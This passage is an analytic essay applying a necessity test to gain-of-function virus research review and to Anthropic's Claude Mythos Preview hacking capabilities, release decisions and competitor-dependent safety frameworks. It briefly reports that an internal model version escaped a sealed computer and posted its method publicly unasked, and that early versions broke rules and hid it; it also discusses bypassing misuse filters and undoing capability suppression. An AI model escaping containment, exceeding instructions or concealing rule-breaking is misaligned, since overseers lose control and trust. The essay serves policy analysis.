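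Still, a written question made the criterion usable. A virologist on the review group could check whether each known method would answer the question. Nobody can do that with an aim as broad as OpenAI's "needs of today's citizens". The reviewers saw the proposal before the altered virus existed, when a refusal could still prevent the danger. The review group could only advise the funding agency, which made the final decision and could stop the work without a court order by withholding the grant.

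### The four projects

HHS reviewed four projects under the framework, according to *Research Reviews*, the official record kept by the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the HHS agency that coordinated the process. All four came through NIAID, NIH's infectious disease institute, and had already passed scientific peer review.

Two of the projects were about how bird flu viruses spread among mammals. Both had won grants in 2013 and moved the money to other work during the pause. In 2018 the reviewers approved them with changes meant to raise the benefits and lower the risks. The reviewers also found, in the words of criterion 4, that no feasible and equally efficacious method would pose less risk. NIAID released the money in 2019, and its support for both projects has since ended.

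NIAID referred the other two projects in 2019 and 2024. In both, the reviewers found the parts involving enhanced pathogens unacceptable as proposed. NIAID funded the rest of the 2019 project and none of the 2024 one. The magazine Reason (2025) repeated the complaint that the panel saw just a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. The record supports the first claim but not the second, because the panel turned down the risky parts of half the projects it reviewed.

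GAO gives a different account of the 2019 project. According to its audit, the review group found the proposal acceptable with additional safeguards, and NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve enhanced pathogens. In both accounts, the dangerous part did not go ahead. But if GAO is right, the reviewers accepted a dangerous method for which the researchers later found a substitute. Either the reviewers applied criterion 4 too leniently, or the researchers used the substitute to answer a lesser question. Outsiders can't tell which, because HHS does not publish proposals it declines to fund.

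HHS published little about its approvals either. It announced that no safer method was adequate but did not say which methods the reviewers had considered or why those fell short. It also kept the reviewers' names and qualifications secret. The group's chair told GAO that this protected their privacy and the integrity of the process, and officials said staff had received threats because people associated them with gain-of-function research. That is a good reason to withhold names, but it does not explain why HHS withheld the reviewers' fields of expertise or how they applied the criteria. GAO recommended in 2023 that HHS share such information, but HHS had not done so by December 2025.

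### Who decided what to review

A stricter reading of criterion 4 would have changed little if the riskiest proposals never reached the reviewers. They could examine only what funding agencies sent them, and HHS had never defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people might take the phrase to mean that research would more likely than not produce an enhanced pathogen, and others that it certainly would. NIH officials said the criteria were clear, but NIAID had written its own guidance telling staff to refer doubtful cases.

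Four referrals is a small number for an agency that told GAO it supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year on pathogens covered by the rules for "dual use" research (research that others could misuse). Most of that work probably involved no enhancement, so the figures do not prove that NIH held cases back. Some applicants may also have changed their plans before HHS saw them. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a later audit, reports that a NIAID committee let researchers choose between going to department-level review, changing or removing the risky work, and submitting a new proposal. If many chose safer work to avoid the review, criterion 4 affected more projects than the four that were referred, but nobody has published a count.

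The definition of a covered pathogen was also narrow. In a draft report of January 2023, the government's biosecurity advisers warned that focusing on pathogens both "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent could miss relevant research, according to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*. A virus that kills a small share of the people it infects can still kill millions if it spreads widely enough, as COVID-19 did. The advisers also wanted tougher rules for deciding whether safer approaches could answer the same question, according to *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know. The framework governed only HHS money, so a company or foundation could pay for the same experiment without that review.

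### Could safer methods have answered the questions?

Supporters of the research argue that it provides some knowledge no other method can, because experiments can show how viruses might evolve beyond the forms already found in nature. Their best example is the ferret studies, which identified types of mutation that could let H5N1 spread through the air among people. H5N1 has since spread to American dairy cattle, and by December 2025 health authorities had confirmed 41 human cases linked to dairy herds since 2024. Scientists who examine samples from these outbreaks can use such findings to recognize worrying genetic changes. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, said when the pause ended that gain-of-function research helps to develop countermeasures against rapidly evolving pathogens, according to the trade publication Feedstuffs.

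Critics suggest computer modelling and "pseudotyping", in which researchers put a surface protein from a dangerous virus on a different virus that cannot spread, as alternatives to making viruses more dangerous. Researchers can also study natural viruses. In 2013, one team isolated a coronavirus from a horseshoe bat and found that it could infect human cells. In 2015, another team reached a similar finding with an engineered virus. GAO classed only the 2015 study as gain-of-function research of concern. The engineered virus was not needed to show that a bat coronavirus could infect human cells, since the 2013 team had already done so, but it may have added something about how one particular viral protein behaves.

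These methods are weaker substitutes for the ferret experiments. A pseudotyped virus can show whether a protein lets a virus into a cell, but not whether the complete virus would spread between animals. Computer models might one day predict that, but researchers would still have to check the predictions against real viruses. The reviewers' finding that no equally good alternative existed is plausible on this narrow question.

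The critics have a better argument when they question the value of the results. One expert told GAO that companies and governments develop vaccines and drugs against threats found in nature, and that nobody knows whether a mutation found in the laboratory will ever appear in nature. This objection concerns suitability and balancing, so it would stand even if no safer method existed. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed said the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the experts split evenly on whether it had helped to produce vaccines and treatments.

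To judge an experiment's benefit, a reviewer could ask which decision about vaccines or surveillance its result would change, though the framework did not require an answer. The American privacy board similarly asked whether phone records had changed the outcome of an investigation. Counting only benefits that led directly to an approved vaccine or drug, as some critics do, is too strict because basic research seldom works that way. Some supporters credit the research with adding to general knowledge that others may use later, but that standard would justify almost any competent experiment.

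### From a necessity test to a ban

In May 2024, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) announced a replacement policy that combined the P3CO reviews with the rules on dual-use research. The policy extended special review to more studies, though to fewer than an earlier proposal would have covered, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for tighter control, gave it an A minus in an interview with The New York Times (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He found it clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would still not get detailed information about risky projects.

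The 2024 policy was to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), an executive order that accused the previous administration of lax oversight. It called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. NIH suspended the projects it had identified, and OSTP took 441 days to revise or replace the policy.

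The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, replaces the whole earlier system. It bars federal money for research that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or resistant to treatment, if significant harm to society could follow. Research that could have such an outcome may receive federal money only after an independent body has checked that it falls outside the ban.

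The new policy has no equivalent of criterion 4 in the 2017 framework, which let a scientist defend very dangerous work by showing that nothing safer would answer the question. That argument can no longer justify a prohibited experiment, because the government has done the balancing in advance for the whole category. Some balancing remains in borderline cases, since a footnote tells reviewers to weigh a study's contribution to medical countermeasures against its possible harm. Safer methods also still matter, because applicants with borderline projects must explain how they will change their experiments to avoid prohibited research.

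Under a ban, reviewers don't have to make the hard factual comparison between methods, but whether research is allowed depends on how the policy defines the prohibited work. The policy says research has the "potential" for an outcome if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which is clearer than "reasonably anticipated". However, it does not define "substantial risk", the term that separates prohibited work from work that can go to review. Lipsitch said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology argued that the broad categories would impede the response to future outbreaks, and one of its officers would rather have the government invest in safe facilities and training, according to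 CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

The policy addresses several of GAO's criticisms about openness. The new body must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report publicly each year. It may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is not covered, so it no longer depends entirely on referrals. But the ban still covers only federally funded work, and the policy acknowledges that stopping the rest would require legislation. The policy also leaves purely computational research unrestricted, even when scientists use it to design new pathogens, unless it involves a country or organisation on a government list of concern. OSTP is to convene a group to monitor how AI and biology combine. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring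 AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this provision with an outright ban on using AI in hazardous projects.

Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance. NIH's notice to researchers, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), keeps the projects suspended until both the body and the guidance are in place. In early December, ASPR listed no reviews under the new policy and promised details of the body "at a later date".

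## Dangerous capabilities described as by-products: Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the frontier developer that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them. The company said it would not release the model to the public. Unlike the bird flu researchers, who meant to make a virus spread more easily, Anthropic says it did not set out to build a model that could hack, and it attributes the ability to general progress in programming. If that explanation is right, a developer who wants an excellent programming model may have to accept a dangerous capability along with it.

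### How the ability arose

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have its cybersecurity abilities. They attributed these abilities to better coding, reasoning and autonomy, and added that the same improvements help the model both repair and exploit flaws. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives the same explanation.

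An exploit is code that uses a flaw to make a computer do something its owner never allowed. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. In one experiment, it tried several hundred times to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser and succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. The test left out some of the browser's usual defences, so the results show how much the model had improved, but not how many real computers it could have broken into.

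The word "explicitly" doesn't rule out indirect training. A company can avoid training a model on hacking exercises and still reward it for finding errors in code, which takes many of the same skills. Anthropic describes its training data only in general terms, so outsiders can't tell how much security material it included.

Necessity doesn't depend on intention. Governments did not adopt data retention laws to record whom innocent people telephone, but the CJEU still counted that as a harm of the laws. Even if Anthropic did not want the hacking ability, a court would ask whether it could have obtained the programming ability without it. The by-product explanation is also weaker for a second model trained in the same way, because the company then knows what to expect.

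### Restricted in April, released in June

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, through Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join.

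A week later, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which came with misuse filters. These filters are separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Approved partners could use Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the hacking filters lifted. Anthropic later suspended access to both models and then restored it.

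Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly Anthropic had moved from deeming no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version. The interval was shorter than the three months Axios mentioned. On 22 May, 18 days before the release, Anthropic still wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent the misuse of such models. Its engineers may have finished strong enough safeguards in those 18 days. But Anthropic had not said beforehand what standard the safeguards had to meet, so an outsider can't tell how much of the change came from better filters rather than a lower standard.

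Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, its report on the model's abilities and risks, states that the company's safety framework did not require Anthropic to withhold the model. In June Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its two risk tiers for hacking and added the filters anyway. Withholding Mythos Preview and adding the filters were both more cautious than the written rules required, which is to the company's credit, but it also means that nobody can check these decisions against those rules.

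### How large the jump was

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index and compared the models with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they had seen results for an earlier version of Mythos Preview. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found a step up over earlier models in its own tests, in a field that was already advancing quickly.

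Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had brought a surge in spending on finding flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with the same money. The startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview.

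Recognising a flaw in code that someone has already singled out is easier than finding it among millions of lines, so AISLE's result may be weaker evidence than it seems. The curl result is harder to dismiss, although it concerns a single project. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

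This matters for necessity because the test compares Mythos Preview with the older, public models. Its clearest gain over them was in writing exploits, the more dangerous of the two abilities.

### Four decisions, four aims

The claim that the model had to have this ability conflates four decisions that Anthropic made at different times and for different reasons. A good argument for one decision may not justify another.

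| Decision | Aim it has to serve | Less harmful alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | A better general-purpose model | Leave out dangerous material; stop at a weaker version |
| Keeping the ability | Repairing software | Suppress it in most copies and keep one specialised model |
| Using the model internally | Faster work at Anthropic | Review it for longer; limit it to the security team |
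| Releasing it | Useful AI for many people | Restrict access; filter out misuse |

Anthropic's best-known aim is protecting critical software. This defined aim can justify letting the makers of a browser scan their own code with Mythos Preview, but not using the model to write Anthropic's own products. At the launch of Fable 5, the company stated a broader aim, to bring advanced AI to "as many users as possible, as quickly and as safely as we can". Because this aim includes speed, a slower release would almost by definition fail to achieve it.

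### Training: leaving out dangerous biology

Developers can try to prevent a dangerous capability by removing the relevant text before training. The best evidence that this works comes from biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

The team first had a language model list key terms from about 24,000 documents on risky biology. A simple program then searched the training text and passed every document with fewer than two of those terms, about 92% of the total. In the strictest version, the team discarded the rest. In a milder version, during the last phase of training, a small classifier checked the flagged documents and removed only those that looked dangerous. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

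The filtered models scored low on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The team then trained the models further on the missing subject, as an attacker who had obtained one might. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of text on that subject, more than ten times as much as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

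Anthropic ran its own experiment in 2025, on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* reports a much weaker effect. Filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing on a test of harmful knowledge and preserved its useful abilities. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge word by word instead of document by document. Their filtering worked better as models grew. The largest filtered model did about as well on medicine as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. That model was still tiny by commercial standards, but the trend counts against the worry that a large model will infer whatever its training text left out.

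O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it in the conversation, for example through a search tool. Every defence they tested failed against an attacker who combined such information with further training. The tests also measured harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and making a weapon takes far more than answering multiple-choice questions.

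Filtering also removes useful text. In the last phase of training, the word list alone removed 9.4% of documents. Adding the classifier cut this to 5%, so nearly half of what the list caught was classified as harmless. A finding of "no loss in unrelated abilities" offers little reassurance to vaccine researchers, because their work is closely related to the filtered material.

Anthropic has already accepted a loss of this kind, though. Fable 5 passes most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, so the general public does without the new model's abilities in biology. A model trained without dangerous biology might serve most of those users about as well, and it would leave less for someone to recover by stealing the model or bypassing its safety filters. Approved biologists would need a separate model. Anthropic could perhaps make one by training a copy on the material it had left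 out, which should cost far less than a second full training run. Nobody has shown that this works at the scale of Fable 5. For biology, then, a developer who calls the capability unavoidable should have to explain why filtering the training data would not be enough.

### Training: why hacking is harder to leave out

Biological weapons depend partly on specific facts, such as which changes make a virus more dangerous, and a developer can remove documents that contain those facts. Hacking depends much more on skill. One of the flaws that Mythos Preview found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It came from small programming mistakes that were harmless separately but together let an outsider crash the machine. To find it, a model has to read code, imagine an unusual input, work out what the program would do, and run it to check, as programmers do when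 they hunt for a bug. Even if a developer deleted every hacking manual from the training text, a model that had learned to program well would still have most of what it needed to hack.

Exploit writing is also useful for defence. A maintainer who receives a bug report wants to know whether the flaw is real and how bad it is, and a working exploit shows both. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview raises few false alarms. The ability therefore serves the aim of repairing software, and the claim passes the suitability step.

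Still, the two skills can be further apart than Anthropic's explanation suggests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 compares Opus 4.8 with Mythos Preview on two tests. Opus 4.8 reproduced a known flaw from a description 78.1% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 83.1% of the time. Opus 4.8 turned Firefox flaws into working exploits 8.8% of the time, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview. Scores on the first test are close to the ceiling, so it probably understates the difference between the models, but the Opus 4.8 results still show that a model can be very good at reproducing known flaws and bad at exploiting flaws.

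That doesn't prove a developer could keep exploit writing at the level of Opus 4.8 while ordinary programming kept improving. The gap may be a stage that models pass through. A developer could find out with another paired test, training one small model with exploit techniques and security exercises and another without them. If both attacked systems equally well, Anthropic's explanation would be much stronger. If the second attacked far less well but programmed almost as well, the ability would no longer look like an unavoidable by-product.

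Another alternative is to stop training early. A developer can't list in advance everything a model will be able to do, whereas the virus reviewers could read a proposal before anyone made the virus. But Anthropic tests versions of a model during training, and wrote that early signs pointed to very strong general abilities. A developer could decide beforehand to stop training if a version passes a certain score on exploit writing, and to resume only once someone has justified going on.

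### Keeping the ability, and using it in-house

Once a model has a dangerous capability, its developer can try to suppress it with further training. O'Brien and colleagues report that people who hold a model's weights can consistently undo this suppression within several hundred training steps. This is a serious weakness for a model that anyone can download, but it matters less for Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, unless someone steals them. Anthropic could have suppressed exploit writing in the version for general use and kept an unsuppressed copy for defenders, at the risk of making the suppressed version worse at programming.

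Anthropic put filters on top of a single model instead. This costs less, and the company can adjust the filters without retraining the model. It later allowed Fable 5.1 to search source code for flaws, which the filters on Fable 5 had blocked. The disadvantage is that the ability remains in the weights, so preventing misuse depends on the filters and on keeping the weights secure.

Internal use came before release but has received less public attention. Anthropic's staff began using an early version widely on 24 February, six weeks before Project Glasswing. For the first time, the company had set aside 24 hours beforehand to check a model's behaviour, mainly to make sure it would not damage internal systems. In a later test, a researcher instructed a version already in internal use to escape from a sealed computer. It did so, then posted details of its method on public websites without being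 asked. In rare cases, early versions broke rules and took steps to conceal it. Anthropic saw no clear case of such concealment in the final version.

Two obvious alternatives were to review the model for longer than 24 hours and to limit it to the security team while everyone else kept using Opus 4.6. To justify rejecting them, Anthropic would have to show the benefit of wider use. Anthropic wrote in its risk update that staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding and for generating data. But when it followed up early reports that the model had made major research contributions on its own, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed, or different in kind. The benefit to software defenders can't justify the wider use, because most of that use was not for software defence.

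### Release: restricted access and filters

The evidence on alternatives is best for release, because Anthropic has tried several ways of releasing the model. In April it gave the model only to vetted partners and monitored their use without blocking anything, so that defenders could work freely. In June it gave everyone a filtered version. In October it set up three tiers of access for security professionals, with fewer blocks for those who qualify.

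Fable 5 is roughly as good at hacking as Opus 4.8, because its filters pass hacking requests to that model. Anthropic's early data showed that more than 95% of sessions never triggered a filter, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed as well as Mythos 5. So a developer can offer most of what such a model does without giving everyone its hacking ability. Whether or not that ability was an unavoidable by-product of training, an unfiltered public release was not necessary, and Anthropic never argued that it was.

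Internal and outside testers found the filters very hard, but not impossible, to break. Anthropic also set them broadly, so they block some harmless requests. The 95% figure is an average over all sessions, so it does not show how unevenly the filters affect users. Someone planning a holiday loses nothing, while a biologist or a security tester may lose most of what makes the new model worth paying for. Tiered access reduces that loss, but it lets Anthropic decide who counts as a legitimate researcher.

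### Do defenders need such a model?

Anthropic argues that defenders need such models to repair software before attackers get the same ability. The argument holds only if rivals will soon build equally capable models, as Anthropic predicts, and if the model speeds up the repair of flaws as well as their discovery.

Anthropic's progress update of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. This comparison is good evidence for Anthropic because it uses two versions of the same browser, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

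Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. It had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75. Including less serious flaws, the dashboard quoted on Openwall's security mailing list (Openwall, 2026) showed 97 known fixes for 1,596 reports. Anthropic expected experts to confirm nearly 3,900 serious flaws from its scans so far, so maintainers had fixed about one in fifty of the expected total. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

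In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found these figures suspicious, complaining that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. Anthropic had said the number was low because maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, most of that time had yet to pass, and some had made repairs without announcing them. But it conceded that the figures also reflected a real problem, because its reports were adding to the load on people who were already overworked.

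Secrecy about unrepaired flaws is reasonable, since publishing them would help attackers. Anthropic partly compensated for this secrecy by publishing digital fingerprints of documents describing some of its findings, so that it can later prove it had the documents at the time. A fingerprint can't show how serious a flaw is or whether an older model would have found it.

If repair is the bottleneck, a model that finds more flaws adds little until maintainers catch up. A model that filters out false alarms and drafts repairs would help more. Mythos Preview is good at finding flaws, but public models can do much of the filtering and repair. In three weeks, companies used Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws, which shows that defenders could achieve a lot without a Mythos-class model. The companies were fixing their own code, which is faster than waiting for volunteers, so the figure isn't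 evidence that Opus 4.7 is the better tool.

A head start is also temporary. If other developers had merely kept to Epoch AI's trend, they would have matched Mythos Preview about seven months after April. In that time, defenders have to write repairs and users have to install them. Carlini and colleagues warn that a capable model can quickly work out an attack from a published repair, which puts anyone who updates late in more danger than before. The defenders' argument therefore supports restricted access combined with money and staff for maintainers. Anthropic supplied some of both, but $4 million in donations is small compared with $100 million in credits for finding more flaws.

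### What goes on the scales

As with the changing-room camera, only the benefits beyond those of the milder options count at the balancing step. For Project Glasswing, these are the extra flaws that defenders repaired because they had Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.7 with the same budget. Anthropic could measure this by giving both models the same code and budget and counting confirmed, repaired flaws. For internal use, the benefits are the extra work that staff completed. For training the model at all, they are everything it does better than a filtered or weaker one, which could be a great deal.

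The harm is also uncertain. AISI judged that Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 could attack small, weakly defended company networks once they had a way in. The test networks had no staff defending them, so the results are weaker evidence of what the models could do to a well-guarded bank. Epoch AI expected that if such abilities became widely available, defenders would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. Hospitals and small firms that update their software late would be among the most exposed, and most of them had no say in any of the four decisions.

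## Scale, speed and the argument that others would do it anyway

Anthropic's case for giving defenders Mythos Preview rested on a prediction that rivals would soon build models just as good at hacking. Developers use the same prediction to defend building ever larger models so quickly. They also argue that both the benefits of AI and safety research depend on the strongest models. A court would consider these arguments separately, because each has a different aim and has to be compared with a different alternative.

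### "The benefits need scale"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He adds that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If stronger models bring such cures sooner, slowing AI development means that more people die before the cures arrive.

A slower schedule would postpone the benefits without cancelling them, so the comparison is between a cure now and the same cure later. If a new drug that would save 600,000 people a year arrived two months late, 100,000 people would die because of the delay, and those deaths deserve full weight at the balancing step. But this calculation assumes that the next model's release determines when the drug reaches patients. Drugs also need laboratory tests and years of clinical trials, whichever model was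 used to find them, and researchers can keep using the models they already have.

Amodei now wants companies to improve their models more slowly, and expects that progress "will still seem fast". On his own view, the benefits don't require the fastest possible schedule. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts AI's great potential more than he argues for it. A judge would object more narrowly that, to show scale is necessary for a benefit, a developer has to name the benefit and estimate how much of it people would lose with smaller or later models.

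### "Safety research needs the strongest models"

Anthropic made this argument in March 2023, in *Core Views on AI Safety*. The company thought it necessary to study safety on frontier systems because large models behave differently from small ones, some safety methods work only on capable models, and the worst problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. It conceded that such research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

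Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. He writes that studying the risks of advanced AI on the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

That weakens the argument for building the next model quickly. A developer that already has a strong model can study it for a year. To justify building a stronger one on safety grounds, it would have to name a safety question that researchers can't answer with the current model, much as the virus scientists had to show that no safer experiment would answer theirs. Such questions probably exist, since a more capable model may deceive its developers in ways a weaker one cannot. But there will always be a stronger model with problems that current models lack,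 so without a specific question the argument would justify any pace.

The aim of safety research also justifies much less than what developers do with their models. Researchers can study a model even if the company never sells it or uses it to speed up work on its successor.

### "Rivals would build them regardless"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic argues more generally, in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is "under intense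 competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

The argument that others would do it anyway combines a claim that restraint would be futile with a claim that a careful company should lead. A developer making this argument needs evidence that rivals would reach the same point without it, and how soon. It also needs evidence that it is more careful than they are.

Amodei's account casts some doubt on the claim that restraint would be futile. He wants Anthropic to start a "Race to the Top", in which its safety practices attract staff and customers and rivals copy them. He says this works best for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". If he is right, rivals would move somewhat more slowly if Anthropic held back. One way followers keep up is distillation, training a model on the output of a stronger one. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares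 That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, suspects that Chinese companies have begun to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder. That is one reader's impression, but a court could ask the companies for evidence.

Dearnaley also defends Anthropic's refusal to stop unilaterally, using rough numbers. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. If a rival is certain to go ahead, stopping lowers the chance of a good outcome. Now let *q* be the probability that a rival builds it after Anthropic stops, and count a world in which nobody builds it as a good outcome. Stopping then leads to a good outcome with probability 0.6*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 − 0.4*q*, which is above 80% whenever *q* is below one half. This calculation ignores the benefits lost if nobody builds AI, and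 most observers would put *q* well above one half. The argument still depends on an estimate of *q*, which developers seldom give.

It also depends on the gap between 80% and 60%, and every company has an incentive to consider itself the careful one, so outside assessments are better evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published safety policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, which supports its claim to be more careful than others, but its score was only 34%. The median was 18%. The scores measure written commitments, so they show little about what a company does in practice, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

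### Safety frameworks that depend on competitors

Developers have written the argument about rivals into their safety frameworks, which explain how they assess and limit severe risks. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. In October 2024 Anthropic added a footnote saying it might lower its safeguards if another company passed a threshold without equivalent ones, because the extra risk from Anthropic's models would be small.

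The February 2026 rewrite went further. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anyone for the company to stop training models. TIME reported that the new policy promised to match or surpass competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if Anthropic's leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors".

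Some readers dispute that the company ever promised to stop even if others did not. In the LessWrong discussion of *responsible scaling policy v3*, one side cited the mention of "escape clauses" in an earlier essay on such commitments. A commenter replied that it would be odd for "we will delay" to imply "unless other groups are not also delaying". An ordinary reader of the 2023 policy would probably have agreed with the commenter.

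| Developer and version | What rivals' conduct can change | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Lower safeguards than the policy otherwise required | Admit the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Whether it delays development | Delay if it leads the race and the risk is significant |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Lower safeguards for a dangerous capability | Confirm the rival's conduct, announce the change, add no meaningful risk, stay more protective than the rival |
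| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Whether it adopts some of the measures | None stated; adoption may depend on the rest of the field |

OpenAI's clause comes closest to what a court would require. The company has to tell the public and confirm that a rival has already released or developed a dangerous system, so a forecast is not enough. Google DeepMind reasoned that some protections do little for society unless everyone adopts them. This is correct for measures such as guarding a model against theft, because a thief will go to the worst-guarded company. But Google DeepMind's wording makes it hard for an outsider to tell when the company would be free to drop a measure.

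These clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to the risk from existing models and tools. Suppose a country's hospitals face a 1% yearly chance of a crippling cyberattack. One company releases a badly guarded model, and the chance rises to 5%. Another releases a similar model, and it rises to 6%. The second company can truthfully say that it added one percentage point. But its model would have added four points if it had come first, and the risk would fall by five if both companies withdrew their models. Each company can point to the other's model to show that withdrawing alone would achieve little.

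Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. OpenAI's requirement to keep its standards above the rival's slows such a decline but can't stop it, because OpenAI can still lower its standards as the rival's fall. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but a developer that properly invokes a clause about competitors in that framework has not violated it.

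Knowing the marginal risk is still useful for judging what one company's restraint would achieve, but publishing only that figure is dangerous. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's new Risk Reports are supposed to cover the overall risk even where a model adds little to it.

### Governments that blamed other governments

Judges have often heard the argument that others would do it anyway in climate cases, where people claim that a government endangers their lives and homes by cutting emissions too slowly. The courts ask whether the state has done enough to protect people, so they do not apply the four-step proportionality test. But the state still has to explain why it could not adopt a more protective policy.

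Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, sued the Netherlands to make it cut greenhouse gas emissions faster. The government had dropped a target of 30% below the 1990 level by 2020 and adopted the EU-wide target of 20%. It argued that the country produced only a tiny share of the world's emissions, and that emissions elsewhere would partly offset Dutch cuts as factories moved abroad and other European companies used the spare emission permits.

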